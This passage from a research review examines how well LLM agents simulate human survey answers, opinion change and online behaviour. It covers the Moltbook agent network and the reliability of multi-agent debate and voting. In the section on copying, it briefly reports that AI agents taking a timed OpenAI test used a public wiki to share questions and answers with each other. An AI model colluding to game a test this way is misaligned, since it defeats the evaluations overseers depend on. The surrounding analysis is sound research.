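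Anthis and colleagues report that the early version of these agents predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people's own answers from two weeks before did. A later version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of background information. The table shows agents given only demographic details, such as age, race and party, and agents given the interview and survey answers. The researchers removed the test questions from those survey answers.

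| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks apart) |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Average error in economic games, on a 0–1 scale | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (two weeks apart) |

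The 72.8 per cent is about 92 per cent of what people achieved when predicting themselves. That ratio makes the result look better than it is, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, which is already 75 per cent of what people achieved. But the interviews and surveys clearly helped, while demographic details alone were barely more accurate than the most common answer. Memorized data is also unlikely to explain the result. The survey is famous, so an LLM may well have learned how Americans usually answer it, but knowing the usual answers would not be enough to know how a particular participant answered.

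The demographic agents were also too alike. Their answers matched those of a generic agent given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, but matched the person's own answers only 61 per cent of the time. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes this tendency as acting like an "average persona". Agents given interviews and surveys matched the person's answers more than the generic agent's.

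A simulation can predict individuals accurately and still get the population wrong. Suppose that 60 per cent of people support a policy and the simulation has no information to distinguish supporters from opponents. Its best guess for each person is "support", which is right 60 per cent of the time but implies that everyone supports the policy. If it instead answered "support" at random 60 per cent of the time, it would get the population right but only 52 per cent of the individuals.

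In the five experiments, the agents were again better at ranking effects by size than at estimating how large they were. For the best-informed agents, the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.92, but they typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so someone who planned a study from this simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. The experiments came from published papers, so the LLM's training data may also have included the original results.

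Giving the agents more background information did not improve their predictions in the economic games. The agents chose the profitable option more often than people did, and their predictions were no better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. People's accounts of themselves in an interview may not show how they act when money is at stake.

Agents can do better on differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether simulations predicted the direction of these differences in opinion surveys, giving half a point for predicting no difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9 per cent and a specially built system 84.3, compared with 76.8 for a statistical model based on demographics. But the direction of a difference is easier to predict than its size. On questions the specially built system had not seen in training, about 4.5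 per cent of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. That is only about one percentage point better than the 5.6 per cent from using the national figure for every group.

The choice of LLM also matters, and newer ones aren't better in every way. In the European study, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on the direction of group differences but slightly better at predicting answers to new questions. Park and colleagues found that demographic agents based on the older GPT-4o had almost the full human spread of answers, unlike those based on Opus 5.5. Anthis and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can also change the answers a lot. A researcher who validates a simulation with one LLM and prompt therefore can't assume it will work with others.

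### Changing their minds as people do

An agent that holds the right opinion may still give it up too easily or for the wrong reasons. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that agents playing people with various opinions tended to drift towards a scientifically accurate consensus. That tendency may be good in a chatbot, but it makes the agents poor subjects for studying why some people reject climate science.

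When the researchers prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the agents' opinions fragmented, much as in classical models. But this is weak evidence about people, because the fragmentation came from a bias the researchers had written into the prompt.

Newer LLMs don't all drift this way. A 2025 study by Piao and colleagues found that agents converged on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, but polarized over politics. In the discussions of electric car subsidies, some recent LLMs came close to consensus and others stayed divided. Researchers have to put people and agents through the same discussion to find out which outcome is closer to human behavior.

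In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, then talked to the other three members one at a time. In each round they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes. At the end they privately rated their agreement again.

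The researchers then created an LLM twin of each participant, gave it the person's demographic details, first opinion, reasons and first post, and had the twins continue the discussion among themselves. Twins based on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with each other too readily. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among the twins. In public posts it fell by 0.08 among people and by 0.18 among the twins, but the difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either figure.

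One participant, for example, started at 1 on a statement that praised mainstream news organizations, and still called them biased in the last round. The participant's twin ended at 6. People also moved towards the views of the person they were talking to, but the twins moved too far. Llama 3.1 came out before the researchers published the real discussions, so memorization can't explain any similarity between them and the simulated ones.

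Training on human discussions helped a great deal. After the researchers trained Llama on messages from other participants, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.06, much closer to the human figure. Two other small LLMs also improved, and the improvement extended to topics not covered in training. These results support Anthis and colleagues, who expected such training to help. But the twins still weren't reliable substitutes for people, because they made errors about who changed their mind and by how much. The errors were larger when twins read each other's messages than when they read the people's actual messages.

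The study also gives some support to the idea that success at one level helps at the next. LLMs that predicted opinions better also predicted changes of opinion better, but this link is partly automatic. Each twin starts from its person's real opinion, so an error in its final opinion is also an error in how far it moved. Predicting opinions well was less closely linked to predicting how much a whole group converged. A fitted DeGroot equation, which uses no language, also did well on that measure, although on average it made public opinions converge far too much.

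Larger LLMs can have the same weakness. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses data from America in One Room, a deliberative poll in which people answer a survey before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. Across 526 personas and 72 questions, none of the LLMs tested revised their opinions as people did, and Gemini, Claude and Llama changed their opinions five to seven times as much. If a real debate moved opinion by 2 percentage points, a simulation with that error would predict a shift of 10 to 14. The poll took place in 2019, so the LLMs' training data may describe its results, but this evidently didn't prevent the error.

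LLMs also change their stance more than people do when the two talk to each other. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions barely shifted afterward, while the LLM's stance moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, usually closer to neutral without switching sides. Larooij and Törnberg describe a similar result from a simulation of Reddit, in which agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more than people do.

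Agents may also be less persuasive than people. The review *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 agents anonymously joined human discussions. People were six times more likely than the agents to influence each other's opinions. But *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites studies that found conversations with LLMs could sway voters, so the result may not hold for every LLM or setting. A simulation is unrealistic whether its agents are more persuasive than people or less.

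Researchers can correct some of these errors if they have records of people in similar discussions. They have no such records for a new kind of situation, which is where a simulation would be most valuable. A 2025 blog post, *llms as behavioral study participants*, reports an emerging consensus that LLMs may never be good substitutes for people for discovering something new about human behaviour.

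### Matching the group for the wrong reasons

LLM agents sometimes match a human group even though they don't behave like its members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares LLM agents with people who played a repeated game in which they could cooperate with their neighbours on a network. The agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but they often differed less from each other than people did, and they followed different rules when responding to their neighbours' choices.

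Suppose, for example, two people with opinions of 1 and 6 talk, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the other. They end up at 1.5 and 5.5. Two LLM agents start from the same opinions but ignore each other, and each drifts a fifth of the way towards the middle of the scale, 3.5. They also end up at 1.5 and 5.5, so the simulation looks perfect.

Now suppose a platform wants to know what happens if it shows people only opinions like their own. Two people who both start at 6 will stay at 6, since they already agree, but the two agents will drift to 5.5. The platform would wrongly conclude that seeing only similar opinions makes people more moderate, because the simulation matched the original outcome but not the influence that produced it.

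*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) looks for this kind of mistake in a simulation of a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. It builds agents from the participants' first survey answers, then compares each stage of the simulation with the real panel. It finds that an LLM discussion can look like deliberation without matching the population's opinions, and that neither the resemblance nor a match in opinions shows that the agents changed their stance because of what others said.

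Two groups can also agree equally well but on different things. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents developed shared descriptions of what they saw. Human groups compared it to real-world things, while groups led by agents settled on sparser descriptions built from geometric parts. A researcher who recorded only whether a group had reached consensus would have missed this difference.

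Starting with data from real people doesn't solve the problem either. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2025) calibrated 100 agents on Twitter users who discussed the 2022 Italian election. The data determined each agent's political coalition, how much it posted and how toxic its posts were. The agents ran on two versions of Llama without the usual safety filters, and they posted, replied and followed each other for 21 simulated days. The researchers ran each setup ten times, unlike most of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review.

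For the smaller LLM with the standard recommendation system, the median correlation between simulated and real shares of replies within each coalition was high, at 0.85, but about 91 per cent of these correlations were not statistically significant. There were only four coalitions, and with four data points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Replies between coalitions matched less well, with median correlations of 0.17 to 0.4, and nearly all the correlations for toxicity were insignificant. Composta and colleagues think longer runs and more realistic starting networks might help, but they describe current simulations as "far from being suited for direct quantitative prediction".

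The agents' political opinions mostly drifted towards neutral, often in sudden steps. The researchers also ran Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, which gave broadly similar but smoother results. They didn't compare either model with how the real users' opinions had changed, so the agreement between the models doesn't show that either was accurate. If Italians became more divided during the campaign, both models were wrong in the same direction.

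## What did a social network of AI agents show?

In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose the agents, the topic and who read whose messages. Nobody had that control over Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while humans read. Meta agreed to buy the site six weeks after it opened, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and it is still running.

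The two sites work alike, so researchers could use the same statistics to compare agents with people. The overall patterns are often similar, even though the conversations behind them differ.

### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an LLM working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins. OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. The owner installs instructions from Moltbook that tell the agent to add an item to that checklist: fetch a file from Moltbook's server and follow it. The steps in the file include checking the feed and perhaps commenting on a post or writing one.

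Moltbook's operators can therefore edit one file and, within half an hour, change what thousands of agents do. In an opinion-dynamics model, this edit would act like a model bias term, since it pushes every agent in the same direction.

### Patterns that look human

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months, up to 6 October. As on human platforms, most posts got little attention and a few got an enormous amount. The number of comments per post had a heavy tail with an exponent of 2.22, somewhat steeper than the 1.7 to 1.9 that earlier research found on Reddit.

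At launch, this tail was consistent with a pure power law. Over the full eight months, a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted better. Anyone who had analysed only the first weeks could have reported a power law that didn't last. Even a lasting power law would have been weak evidence of how the agents interact, because many processes produce heavy tails.

De Marzo and his co-authors also measured how attention fades. If $N(t)$ is the number of comments a post has at age $t$, its growth over the last half hour is

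$$\gamma(t) = \frac{N(t)}{N(t - 30\text{ min})} - 1$$

Averaged over posts, this fell roughly as $1/t$, with a fitted exponent of −1.23. Earlier researchers had found a $1/t$ decline on Twitter, and De Marzo and colleagues took the similarity as a sign of "universal mechanisms" of attention.

But $\gamma$ falls as $1/t$ even if attention doesn't fade at all. Suppose a post gains one comment every half hour. In the last half hour of its first 10 hours, its total rises from 19 to 20, or 5.3 per cent. In the last half hour of its first 100 hours, the total rises from 199 to 200, or 0.5 per cent. The percentage growth is about a tenth of what it was, although comments are still arriving at the same pace. Attention on Moltbook does fade, since the fitted decline is steeper than $1/t$ and most posts go quiet within hours. Still, two platforms can both have exponents near −1 partly because of how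 researchers define $\gamma$.

The shape of discussions is another pattern that Moltbook shares with Reddit and Twitter, but for a different reason. A discussion's depth is its longest chain of replies, and its width is the largest number of comments at any one level. On all three platforms, depth times width is roughly proportional to the number of comments, so discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow. One well-known way to get this result is a branching process in which depth and width both grow as the square root of the number of comments, so 100 comments might be 10 deep and 10 wide. On Moltbook, depth hardly grows, and a discussion with 100 comments is more likely to be 3 deep and 33 wide, which gives about the same product.

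The clearest difference from people is in the votes. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook,

$$\text{upvotes} \propto (\text{comments})^{0.79}$$

so a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes. The exponent stayed between about 0.76 and 0.87 in every subset of the data. A general reluctance to upvote can't explain it, because that would reduce votes on small and large discussions alike and leave the exponent at 1. De Marzo and his co-authors also ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, contentious topics and votes that stop arriving before the comments do.

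Their list does not include repeat commenting. If an agent can vote only once on a post but comment many times, and repeat comments are more common in large discussions, upvotes will grow more slowly than comments. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would test this.

### Conversations that don't

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied how agents on Moltbook interacted during the site's first 40 days. In 91.4 per cent of threads with comments, the post's author never commented. On Reddit, authors take part in 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads. In only 3.3 per cent of the links between Moltbook agents had each agent replied to the other, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. A program that classifies arguments found no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6 per cent of cases, and outright disagreement in 0.01 per cent.

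Some of these comparisons are uneven. The 22 per cent is the share of follows on Twitter that are mutual, not the share of replies. Reciprocity on Moltbook also depended on when researchers measured it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found 19.7 per cent in the first three and a half days, when only about 6,000 agents had been active. The figure for arguments is hard to judge without running the same program on human threads, where jokes and thanks would also count as unrelated.

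Measured thread depth depends on which threads a study counts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 per cent of threads, no comment received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues put this at 13.2 per cent, but counted only threads with at least 25 comments. A thread with one comment can't contain a reply to a comment, so the two figures are compatible. Both studies found that even larger threads rarely develop long exchanges.

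*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped which agents had replied to which others by 2 February. The network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links, so an agent had replied to about nine others on average, which is close to the average in human networks of that size. Hou and Ji concluded that Moltbook grows under constraints similar to those on human networks, but a single snapshot can't show how a network grows.

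The network's internal structure was less like that of a human network. A tenth of the agents received nearly half of the incoming links, and most links ran one way. Groups of three agents with a link between every pair were rarer than in a randomly rewired network where every agent kept its number of links. Hou and Ji acknowledge that the platform's design may explain some of these differences.

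*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that accounts for Moltbook being younger than Reddit. It compares Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own communities. On early Reddit, communities that shared many members also had similar topics. Their average similarity was 0.61, compared with 0.34 when the researchers shuffled the topics. On Moltbook, the figures were 0.43 and 0.35, so it was much harder to predict the topics of the communities an agent visited from one of the others. Moltbook's communities also drifted away from the topics in their names, while Reddit's did not.

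Early Reddit was also growing, whereas Moltbook shrank after a burst of activity at launch. By October it still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but the number of agents active each week had fallen more than 90 per cent from a peak of 124,000. Only a few dozen agents were joining each day.

### When the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of Moltbook's instruction files from an internet archive and compared activity before and after six changes:

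| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on each agent's comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90 to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | First-day posts and comments fell from 33 to 4 per new agent |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell by 83% |
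| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8 to 16% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, which discourages routine posting | Posts fell by 48% |

They conclude that limits and explicit steps in the checklist change behaviour, while general advice elsewhere in the files does not. For example, the files had long recommended upvoting good posts, but upvoting became a checklist step only in March.

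Group behaviour clearly shifted around these dates, but there was no comparison group, and some of the effects are less clear than they look. For example, cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83 per cent after the ban, but their share of all posts there only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. This implies that all other posts fell by about 79 per cent in the same period, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts can't be due to the ban.

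The first-day limits don't fully explain how new agents behaved afterward either. The limits allowed 20 comments, but the average for new agents fell from about 29 to 0.4. These agents also averaged 3.6 posts, above the limit of three. Nearly three times as many new agents joined in the week after the change as in the week before, so the later arrivals may have been a different kind of agent.

The March checklist told agents to make replying to comments on their own posts their first priority. The share of threads in which authors took part fell slightly, from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, despite the new step. The data end a few days after the change, though. Posting fell much more, but this followed a surge the week before, and posting stayed above its mid-February level.

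So the instruction files probably affect how active agents are more than how they treat each other. But a researcher who didn't know about the files could still mistake a sudden change in the whole group for social contagion when the cause was an edited checklist, which is part of the agents' shared environment, like the new restaurant in the obesity debate.

### Who was posting?

Some of the activity may not have come from autonomous agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how its researchers gained access to the site's database within minutes. They found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register accounts in bulk with a simple program, and people could post as agents. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw at the start of February, outsiders could also edit existing posts.

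The average of 88 doesn't describe the agents in most studies, because only about 12 per cent of registered accounts ever posted or commented. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts that owners had linked to their agents, and found that almost every one was linked to a single agent. They concluded that nobody was running large numbers of agents. But 98.8 per cent of these X accounts had the default picture and at least half had no followers, so one person could easily have set up many of them.

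*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent that follows its scheduler should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it to post disrupts that pattern. The method combines several such signals and checks the timing against a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Irregular timing alone would not show that a person was involved, because programs can be irregular too. Of the 100 most active long-lived agents in Zerhoudi's data, 99 posted irregularly, and many did so in bursts far too fast for a person.

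The site also had a lot of spam. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of early messages were exact copies of others, and that seven texts accounted for 16 per cent of all messages. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 kinds of malicious activity on the site and describes two spam campaigns in detail.

De Marzo and his co-authors removed posts whose comments were mostly duplicates or came from very few accounts. These made up 0.8 per cent of posts but had about 10 million comments, half of all stored comments. Removing them was sensible, but flooding produces the huge threads that make up a heavy tail, so the exponent may depend on the thresholds they chose.

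### Shared laws or a shared design?

The similarities may arise because any large group competing for attention behaves in much the same way, whether its members are people or LLMs. De Marzo and his co-authors lean towards this view, and suggest that the agents follow majorities and prefer popular content. The similarities may instead come from Reddit's design, which Moltbook borrowed. A feed that ranks posts by votes makes successful posts more visible, whether its readers are people or agents.

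Some of Moltbook's concentration certainly came from its design. Every example post in the instruction files used the "general" community, and 63 per cent of all posts ended up there, although many were automated cryptocurrency messages. De Marzo and his co-authors left "general" and the other default communities out of their analysis of community sizes. But Di Ciocco and colleagues found large differences between two sites with similar layouts, so the layout doesn't determine how participants treat each other. This doesn't explain why the overall patterns match.

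Researchers could make more progress if they knew what each agent had seen before it acted. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses a record of this from a site other than Moltbook. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test for OpenAI discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to pass each other questions and answers. An agent could find pages only by guessing their names or by looking at a list of recent edits.

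The chance that an agent wrote on a page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. Once a page had a few authors, the number of agents who had already written there made little difference. A simulation with this rule produced a similar heavy tail, with 0.5 per cent of simulated pages attracting at least 40 agents, compared with 0.7 per cent of real ones. The rule works because each edit puts a page back at the top of the list of recent edits, where the next agent is likely to see it.

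This is better evidence than a match with the heavy tail alone, because the researchers could check the rule against individual choices. It also points to recency, whereas the Moltbook study suggests a preference for popular content. If the wiki had listed its pages alphabetically, the same agents might not have produced a heavy tail, so the explanation involves both the agents and the wiki's design.

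But the wiki data share a weakness with the obesity studies. Groups of agents received the same task at about the same time, so the most recently edited pages were often the ones a new agent needed anyway. Some of what looks like copying may be agents with the same task independently choosing the right page.

Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment on a copy of Moltbook. They could give identical agents identical instructions, then show some groups the newest posts first and others a random selection. If the heavy tail appeared only in the newest-first groups, the order of the feed would be responsible. They could also replace the LLMs with a simple program that comments on a random post near the top of the feed. If the program produced the same heavy tail and the same decline in comments, neither pattern would be evidence of social behaviour.

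Researchers can measure the effect of the agents themselves by changing the agents while keeping the site and instructions the same. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) does this on Moltbook. Its agents all follow the same checklist about every 20 minutes for a week, but differ in personality, LLM or safety rules. The checklist's first step is to answer any comments on the agent's own posts, so agents that return to their threads may just be following it. But if agents with one LLM return more often than agents with another, the checklist can't explain the difference.

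## What goes wrong when an agent group is designed on the wrong model?

Developers use groups of LLM agents to grade answers, solve problems and make predictions, usually because several opinions seem safer than one. This works best if the agents make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If they make the same mistakes, the developer pays for many opinions that are worth only two or three independent ones, and may trust a unanimous answer that is wrong.

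### How many opinions is a group worth?

Suppose each of $n$ agents makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two agents have correlation $r$. The variance of the group's average error is then

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The average error of $m$ independent agents has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

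$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 30 agents and a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.3$, the effective sample size is $n_{\text{eff}} = n/(1 + (n-1)r) = 30/9.7$, or about 3. Adding more agents hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/r$, which is 3.3 here. The formula comes from survey sampling and applies unchanged to LLMs.

Several researchers have measured $r$ for LLMs that answer separately. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked LLMs from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLMs choose the better of two responses. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines trading calls.

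| Group | Average $r$ | Worth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open LLMs, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine LLMs from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, trading calls | 0.96 | 1.03 | *Unanimously Bullish* |

Kohli's nine LLMs agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Kohli estimates that groups of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on such tasks, but this comparison favours people, because the majority human answer was counted as correct.

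Using better LLMs doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two LLMs were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate the two LLMs were, the more often their errors matched.

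But shared errors matter less when errors are rare. The three LLMs worth 1.4 votes reached 93.3 per cent accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of 11 stronger and weaker LLMs, worth 3.8 votes, reached 91.5 per cent. The effective number therefore helps in judging how much to trust agreement within a group, but it doesn't show which group is most accurate.

### Agreement after a discussion

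Agents that read each other's messages can lose more of their independence. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues measured this in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), using groups of 25 agents that discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. All the agents in a group ran on the same small LLM (Llama 3.1, Mistral or Qwen2.5). Twelve started on each side and one was neutral. A different LLM scored each message from −1 to 1.

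For each group, the researchers also ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier text. They defined homogenization as a fall in the variance of the agents' stances. The solo agents lost 44 per cent of their variance on average, and the groups lost between 70 and 86 per cent, depending on the network. Groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs.

In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of these, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. DeGroot's averaging would have brought these groups, which started evenly balanced, close to neutral, so a developer who expected a compromise would have been badly wrong. But the questions have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the groups became less accurate.

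Fadel and colleagues tried three ways to preserve differences among agents by changing how they read and respond to arguments. The most effective hid who wrote each argument, merged near-identical arguments and brought back arguments from a side that had almost disappeared. An agent could change its stance only if it moved in the same direction whichever side's arguments it read first. An agent that stopped changing its stance had to respond to an argument for the opposite side.

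The procedure doubled the average final variance from 0.113 to 0.226, and no group reached complete consensus. But the variance still halved by the last round in 91 of 108 runs, typically about one round later than without the procedure. The benefit is somewhat uncertain because the LLM that scored the stances was also part of the procedure. Without such measures, more than 60 per cent of the groups' loss of variance came by round 2, so a developer who wants independent judgments should collect them before the agents read each other's messages.

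Newer LLMs may change their answers less often. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents, running on versions of GPT-5.6 and two open LLMs, discuss 50 opinion questions. In over 92 per cent of comparisons, an agent's final answer was the same as its first. But the agents reported strong agreement with each other's arguments in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when told to be friendly, and in only 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. A developer who counts expressions of agreement may mostly be measuring the tone of the prompt.

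### Debate or a simple vote?

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple vote taken before any discussion, using five copies of a small LLM on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5, one agent averaged 72 per cent accuracy, the best form of debate 74 and the simple vote 77. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 62, 70 and 72. Debate beat the vote on some benchmarks, such as medical questions with Qwen2.5.

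Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose its initial belief is worth three votes for the right answer and two against, or 60 per cent. It reads a peer's answer, which is also right with probability 0.6. Its belief then rises to 4/6 or falls to 3/6, and the expected value is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

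On average, the debate changes nothing. The same is true of the voter model, where an opinion's chance of winning equals its initial share. If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. But if they copy each other at random until they all agree, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

Debate can do better if good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how much better they must be. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right, $a$ the probability that a wrong agent corrects itself in a round, and $b$ the probability that a right agent switches to a wrong answer. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, accuracy rises only when

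$$p < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the limit is 75 per cent. One round of debate would raise the accuracy of weaker agents from 60 to 66 per cent, but lower that of stronger agents from 85 to 81 per cent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of agents had beaten a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the one agent could answer several times and combine the results. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they aren't a representative sample.

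In a new experiment with Llama 3.1, debate was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than voting when both used the same amount of text, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.5 points less accurate to 3.5 points more accurate. There was a clearer difference in unanimous wrong answers, which occurred on 16.4 per cent of questions after debate and 2.4 per cent with five independent answers.

Other results are more favorable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate does slightly better than voting on average, though many of its wins and losses cancel out. In one test in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate among different LLMs raised the quality score of creative work from 79.2 to 85.6, but made the outputs slightly more alike.

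### Remedies for the wrong problem

A developer can try changing who reads whose messages if agents agree because they influence each other. But if they agree because they all drift towards the same stance, as Probine's fitted bias term suggests, that change should barely move the group's average, and changing the LLM, the prompt or the evidence should move it more. This is an inference from the equation, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

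Fadel and colleagues tested three networks. In one, everyone read everyone. In the others, agents had six or seven neighbours on average, either in a "small world" of mostly local links with a few shortcuts, or in two loosely connected blocks. The table gives the average final variance:

| LLM | Agents alone | Everyone connected | Small world | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.423 | 0.068 | 0.154 | 0.092 |
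| Mistral | 0.270 | 0.011 | 0.175 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.281 | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.156 |

The network made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 but may have mattered a lot for Mistral. With only 12 runs per cell, none of the differences between networks is statistically significant within any single LLM. The fully connected agents also read about four times as many messages, so the difference could be due to either the amount of reading or the pattern of links. A comparison of variances also can't test the main prediction, which is about where the average ends up.

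There is better evidence that the LLM and prompt matter, since both affected how far opinions converged in Djurdjevac Conrad's discussions of car subsidies. But none of these experiments varied the network, the LLM, the prompt and the evidence one at a time to see which moved the average most.

Changing the prompt may also do little to reduce shared factual errors. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the answers and made the LLMs' output more random, and the nine judges were still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced their worth to 1.9 votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different strategy, such as working backwards, didn't help either.

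### When every agent changes at once

Many opinion models include random changes that affect each agent separately. In a large group, these mostly cancel out. An update to the LLM that all the agents run on could change every agent on the same day, as could an edit to a shared instruction file like Moltbook's. If individual errors have standard deviation $s$ and the shared error has standard deviation $c$, the variance of the group's average error is

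$$c^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If $s$ is 10 and $c$ is 5, the typical error is 11.2 for one agent and 5.1 for 100. It never falls below 5, however many agents the developer adds.

An update could also push a group past a tipping point. In De Marzo's experiments, 1,000 agents needed a majority force of about 3.5 to reach full agreement. If an update lowered every agent's majority force from 4 to 3, the group would in practice never fully agree, even with the same task and network.

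None of the studies here tested a real update, but Kim and colleagues simulated a related problem in hiring, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used an LLM chosen at random, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same ranking from one LLM, 75 per cent would get none, and an update that changed the ranking would change it at every firm.

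### Which differences are useful?

An obvious remedy is to mix LLMs. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two agents with different LLMs and personas did slightly better than 16 identical ones. On one set of science questions, voting was 81.3 per cent accurate with identical agents, 81.5 with different personas, 83.8 with different LLMs and 87.5 with both.

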